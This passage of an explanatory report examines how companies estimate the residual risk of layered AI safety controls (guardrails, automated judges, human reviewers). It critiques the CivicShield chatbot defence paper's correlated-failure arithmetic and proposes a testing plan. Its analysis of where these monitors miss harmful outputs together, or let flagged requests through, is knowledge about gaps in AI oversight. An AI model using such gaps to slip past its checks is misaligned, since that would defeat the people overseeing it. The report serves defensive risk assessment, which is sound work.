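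Each control was tested alone, so a company can't add the returns together. The separate reductions in expected loss from access control and redaction add up to about $474,000, about 1.5 times the entire loss without controls, because both prevent the same leaks. The counts can still help a company choose a first control for this system. Access control did at least as well as the others against each of the three costly attacks, so it would rank first under most plausible assumptions about losses.

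### An assumed correlation in CivicShield

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots. It estimates how often attacks that begin with harmless questions and escalate over several messages would get past four of the layers. Patil also simulated how some of the layers handle attacks, including 40 of this type.

| Layer | Assumed miss rate | Missed in the simulation |
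|---|---|---|
| Filter for the meaning of messages | 30% | 25% |
| Tracker of risk across the conversation | 15% | 0% |
| Detector of unusual conversations | 20% | 2.5% |
| Human reviewer | 5% | Not tested |

Multiplying the assumed rates gives an attack success rate of 0.045%, or a risk-reduction factor of about 2,200. Because the layers may fail together, Patil recalculates the rate with a correlation parameter. The success rate is 0.8% when the parameter is 0.3, 3.5% at 0.5 and 8.2% at 0.7, so the risk-reduction factor falls from 125 to 12 across values that Patil considers realistic. Patil says the parameter is itself an estimate and that researchers need to measure how the layers' failures are correlated.

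The calculation has problems besides the missing measurement. Patil's parameter isn't the statistical correlation used earlier. It sets a point between the product of the four miss rates and the miss rate of the worst layer:

success rate = (product of miss rates)^(1 − ρ) × (worst layer's miss rate)^ρ

With a worst rate of 30%, this formula gives 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%, so the published figures are two to three times too high for the stated inputs. The 8.2% figure is also impossible if the reviewer sees every attack and misses 5%, because no more than 5% could then get past all four layers. Patil justifies the 5% miss rate by saying that reviewers catch most flagged cases. But if reviewers see only flagged cases, they can't stop attacks that the other three layers miss. At least 0.9% of attacks would then succeed even if the layers were independent, which is 20 times the 0.045% estimate.

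The simulation can't show which figure is right. The automated layers detected all 40 escalating attacks, which is consistent with any attack success rate up to about 7%. Patil wrote these attacks and programmed the risk tracker to respond less when the meaning filter detects little sign of an attack, so some of the dependence between the layers is also an assumption.

Across the full mix of 716 attacks, the automated layers blocked only 29.3%, flagged 43.6% without blocking them, and missed 27.1%. In Patil's design, the chatbot still processes a flagged request, a further check compares the verdicts of several models, and a person reviews the conversation later. The simulation included neither the check nor the review. If the check fails, the user may receive a harmful answer before even a perfect reviewer could stop it.

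## How risk committees read the figures, and what a report can state instead

An analyst who knows where every rate came from still has to present a few figures to a committee. Its members probably won't open the worksheet and may spend ten minutes on the item, so their response to "1,000-fold reduction" depends partly on how people treat numbers they can't check.

### Numbers that readers know to be arbitrary

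When people estimate an unfamiliar quantity, they tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews the research, including the best-known experiment, by Tversky and Kahneman (1974). Participants spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

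Irrelevant numbers also influence professionals' judgments in their own field. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, asked practising judges and prosecutors, with 13 years' experience on average, to sentence a shoplifter in a fictitious case. Each read a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, with a note that the number was random. Those who read nine gave longer sentences. In another experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give either three or nine. Although 79% of them said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, it still influenced their sentences.

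Anchoring can have a large effect. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes judges who considered a sentencing demand of either 34 or 12 months from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. The higher demand led to sentences almost eight months longer, about a third of the 22-month difference between the demands.

These results suggest that writing "assumed" beside the slide's figures won't stop them from influencing the committee. According to Englich, neither warning people about anchoring nor motivating them to be accurate reduces it. Experienced judges were as easily influenced as junior lawyers but felt more certain of their decisions. Even defence lawyers moved their recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing. A colleague whose job is to challenge the analyst should therefore write down an estimate before seeing the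 slide.

Arguing against the number seems to reduce anchoring on it. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) found that a suggested price for a used car influenced car experts less if they first gave reasons why the price might be wrong. A committee chair could ask each member for one reason the true number of harmful outputs might be far above 2.

None of these participants sat on a risk committee. They also had to produce a number, whereas a committee usually approves or rejects something, so the effect on its decisions may be smaller. The published experiments on legal decisions also seem to overstate the effect, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

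### Precision and stated uncertainty

Readers seem to adjust less from a precise number than from a round one. In *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008), people guessed a product's actual cost after seeing its retail price, and their guesses stayed closer to the retail price when it was precise than when it was round. Readers may therefore question "a 57.9-fold reduction" less than "about 60-fold", even if both figures come from the same assumed rates, so a report should give only as many digits as the evidence supports.

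Analysts sometimes leave out a range because they fear it will make them look unsure. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Stating uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers described it in words instead of giving a numerical range.

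On this evidence, "between 2 and 55 a month" is better than "2 a month, although this is uncertain". The range also gives the committee figures to plan with. But the readers in these experiments were members of the public with no decision to make, and a committee under pressure to approve a launch might be less tolerant of a wide range.

### Why a coloured matrix isn't safer

A committee that distrusts made-up numbers may prefer a risk matrix, which sorts risks by likelihood and severity and gives each combination a colour. Someone still has to estimate both quantities to place a risk in the matrix, even though the result looks less precise than a figure such as "1,000-fold".

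*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that sorting risks into a few bands loses much of the information needed to rank them. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. If frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is probably common with AI systems, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random.

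Suppose the company's matrix has a "likely" band for 10 to 100 harmful outputs a month, and a harm is "serious" if each case costs over $1,000 and "minor" otherwise.

| Harm (invented figures) | Cases per month | Cost per case | Monthly loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked account details | 11 | $1,100 | $12,100 | Likely and serious: red |
| Careless financial advice | 90 | $900 | $81,000 | Likely and minor: amber |

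The amber risk costs nearly seven times as much as the red one. The "likely" band also contains both 12 and 55 harmful outputs a month, so analysts whose estimates differ that widely can choose the same rating, just as they can both say "low". A matrix can still help a committee list its risks and decide which to discuss, but it doesn't make up for an unmeasured miss rate.

### The Shuttle's 1 in 100,000

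The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that people in the programme put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The engineers gave the higher estimates and the managers the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

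The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman left out the early flights of new designs and thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that these were unmanned rockets, and that for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A committee could ask the same question when someone argues that the controls must be effective because the system is too important to fail.

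For the main engines, Feynman collected four estimates of the chance of failure.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers reported to the managers, so the estimate became over 300 times more favourable on the way up the same organisation.

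Changes in what counted as a failure also made the engines look safer. Under the aviation regulator's rules, a cracked turbine blade was a failure. NASA came to count only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had failed. An AI control's miss rate can fall in the same way if the company begins to count every output sent for review as caught.

NASA officials also reassured themselves with a "safety factor of three", because hot gas on an earlier flight had eroded a rubber seal only a third of the way through its radius, and in a test the seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that engineers had not designed the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. Near misses in an AI system should be read the same way. If the reviewer catches a harmful output that both the guardrail and the judge missed, two of the three layers have failed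 together, even though the stack as a whole has worked.

NASA lost two of the Shuttle's 135 flights before retiring it in 2011. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. The engineers had no precise measurement either, but their estimate was consistent with how rockets had performed.

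### Why bank supervisors gave up on internal models

Banks must hold capital against operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. From 2006, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, let some banks calculate this capital with their own models. Under this "advanced measurement approach", a bank estimated the loss it would exceed in only one year in 1,000, although no bank had close to 1,000 years of records.

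The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed ending the Advanced Measurement Approach, and the final standard of December 2017 did so. The stated reasons were that the advanced approach was inherently complex and that banks' modelling practices varied too widely to compare the results. This had made calculations of banks' risk more variable and had "eroded confidence in risk-weighted capital ratios". The proposal also described supervisors' experience with the models as "mixed" (quoted in Finadium, 2016).

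The Basel Committee therefore argued that the models' results were hard to compare, and didn't say that the models had generally understated losses. AI risk figures are also hard to compare. One analyst can turn miss rates of 10%, 20% and 5% into a factor of 1,000 and another into a factor of 36, without either making an arithmetical mistake. A risk committee that sees only the final factors can't tell whether two products differ in risk or only in their analysts' methods.

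Companies can't yet copy the replacement, a single formula that combines figures from a bank's accounts with its own past losses, because few have a long enough record of losses from AI failures. But a company can choose one method for all its products and keep it from quarter to quarter. If the factor then rises, the committee will at least know that the analyst didn't change the method.

### What the rules require

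Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks until they judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It sets no acceptable rate, but providers must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. They don't have to multiply the numbers they choose into a risk-reduction factor. The article applies to those who develop a high-risk system or market it under their own name. Companies that only use such a system have different duties.

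In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Organisations that follow it document the residual risk to buyers and users, and the risks they cannot or will not measure. NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes a voluntary version for financial firms, with 230 controls, from a partnership led by the US Treasury.

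US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026, so a report that still cites the 2011 version is out of date. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no numerical standard, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. It excludes generative and agentic AI. Even without that exclusion, it probably wouldn't cover the multiplication on the analyst's slide, because its definition of a model leaves out simple arithmetic such as a spreadsheet calculation.

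Its principles are still useful here. The regulators advise banks to assess the combined risk of several models, including the risk from shared assumptions or data. They recommend "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough standing to get changes made. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, they suggest that the bank tell those affected about the model's limitations and perhaps restrict its use.

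In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) withdrew the same 2011 guidance for the national banks it supervises and promised to request information on banks' use of AI. In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that the framework has four illustrative risk tiers but no mandatory scoring formula.

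Examiners may look closely at human oversight. The framework covers whether reviewers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, and Steptoe warns that naming a reviewer may not be enough. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises that banks may need to show evidence of the human oversight their assessments rely on, and suggests keeping records of approvals and interventions. Such records show that review took place, and a seeded test would also show how often reviewers missed harm.

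None of these rules requires a company to report a single residual-risk number or a risk-reduction factor. A company that has to judge residual risk can state a range and the reasons for it.

### The slide rebuilt as one page

Suppose the company has now tested its guardrail and its judge on 50 harmful cases each, but still has not tested its reviewers. The analyst replaces the slide with a page that begins with the evidence for each layer. All the details are invented.

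| | Guardrail | Automated judge | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Source | Measured | Measured | Analyst's assumption |
| Sample | 5 misses in 50 cases | 10 misses in 50 cases | None |
| 95% interval | 3.3% to 21.8% | 10.0% to 33.7% | None |
| Date of test | 8 September 2026 | 15 September 2026 | Never tested |
| Version | Release 4.2, threshold 0.5 | Model of 1 September, prompt 7 | Current instructions |
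| Coverage | All outputs, according to logs | All outputs the guardrail passed, according to logs | Unknown; the calculation assumes all outputs the judge passes |

The reviewer's column would probably attract the committee's attention first. On the old slide, the 5% looked the same as the other two rates.

Below this, the analyst shows what the joint miss rate would be under different assumptions, since nobody has measured it. The least favourable figure comes first because readers are likely to anchor on the first number they see.

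| What the calculation assumes (invented example) | Harmful outputs released per month | Risk-reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail at the upper end of its interval, nothing about the other layers | Up to 436 | At least 4.6 |
| The three miss rates are right, nothing about how misses overlap | Up to 100 | At least 20 |
| The three rates are right, but some outputs are very hard for every layer | 55 | 36 |
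| The reviewer misses 86.4%, and the layers miss independently | 35 | 58 |
| The three rates are right, and the layers miss independently | 2 | 1,000 |

Only the first line is based entirely on measurements, and it still assumes that the 50 test cases resemble live ones. The figure of 36 depends on invented values for how hard some outputs are, so it illustrates the effect a plausible overlap could have and is not a forecast.

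The company's reviewers may miss far less than 86.4%, because that figure comes from Anthropic's test of a different task, in which people approved a coding agent's commands. The analyst includes it because the 5% wasn't measured on anyone. If the reviewers did miss 86.4%, the guardrail would have the lowest miss rate, and the guaranteed factor on the second line would also fall, from 20 to 10.

The figures 58 and 36 would be better printed as "about 60" and "about 40". The analyst should also state that every monthly figure in the table depends on the assumed 2,000 harmful outputs before controls.

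### What would change the decision

The page also needs to state the decision the committee has to make, or the committee may note the range and move on. Suppose the company will accept up to 20 harmful outputs a month. Only the last line of the table meets this limit, so whether to approve a full launch depends on whether the layers miss independently and the reviewer's 5% is right.

The analyst therefore recommends starting with a tenth of the traffic. If the three miss rates are right, at most 10 harmful outputs a month would then get through, however much the misses overlap. But the measurements alone can't rule out as many as 44.

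The next measurement is a test of 300 harmful cases on the whole stack, and the page states in advance what each result would mean:

- If no case gets past all three layers, the joint miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. That is under 20 harmful outputs a month, and the company extends the product to all its traffic.
- If between one and six get through, the result doesn't settle the matter. The company stays at a tenth of the traffic and plans a larger test.
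- If seven or more get through, the joint miss rate is above 1% at the same confidence. The company keeps the limit on traffic and changes the controls before testing again with new cases.

If the old slide is right, the stack has about a 74% chance of a clean result. If the true factor is 58 or 36, the chance is under 1%, so the test distinguishes the slide's figure well from either of these. Writing the rule down before the test prevents people from deciding afterwards that two misses are acceptable. A test of 473 cases that allows one miss would support the same claim, and a stack that performs as the slide says would have a 92% chance of passing it.

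If two people each spend 20 minutes preparing and labelling every case, at $60 an hour, the 300 cases take 200 hours and cost $12,000. Running them through the stack adds little, because only about 6 to 21 would reach the reviewers. If each harmful output costs the company $5,000, as in an earlier example, 55 a month would cost $265,000 more than 2 a month, so the test is cheap by comparison.

The company could also check the assumed 2,000 by labelling the stratified sample of about 4,400 outputs described earlier, which would take about 37 hours at 30 seconds per output.

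### Questions for a committee member

A member doesn't need statistics to find the weak points in such a report. These questions would have exposed most of the problems with the original slide:

- Which of these rates did somebody measure on our own system, and how many harmful cases did they use?
- What happens to the total if all the layers tend to miss the same outputs? An analyst who has only multiplied the rates won't have an answer.
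- Does the reviewer read everything the judge passes, a sample of it, or only what the judge flags?
- Have the model, the threshold or the instructions changed since the tests?
- Who tried to prove the figure wrong, and did they make their own estimate before they saw it?
- How many failures should our incident log contain if the figure is right, and how many does it contain?
- What result would make you withdraw the figure?

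A good answer to one of these may be "we don't know". The member can then ask what it would cost to find out.

### When the committee wants one number

A committee may have to rank 40 risks, and a page of assumptions for each would be unworkable. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance that encourages organisations to state technology risks, including those from AI, in terms comparable to their other risks. The Basel Committee similarly wanted a single figure, because a bank has to hold a definite amount of capital.

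A company can report a single number, but which number is right depends on how it will be used. To check whether a product is within a limit, the committee should use the figure the evidence supports, here at least 4.6-fold. This figure makes the product look bad, but it gives the team a reason to run the 300-case test, because a clean result would raise it to 100-fold.

An average over several scenarios is a better basis than such a cautious figure for deciding how much to spend on another control. One example is the 23 harmful outputs a month calculated earlier from three joint miss rates, treated as equally likely. The analyst must disclose that the scenario probabilities are a judgement.

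Using the cautious figure for AI alone could also distort the ranking. If other managers enter their best guesses in the risk register, the AI product will move up the list because its analyst was more careful. The company can avoid this by asking for the same kind of figure in every row, or by adding a column that shows whether anyone has measured it.

Listing several figures on one page also creates a risk that members will quote whichever suits them. Someone who wants a quick launch can repeat the 1,000 from the table without the words beside it. The committee should therefore decide which line it will rely on before it sees the results, and the clerk should copy that line into the register with its source and date. For now, the entry would read "at least 4.6-fold, guardrail test of 50 cases, September 2026; reviewers not tested".
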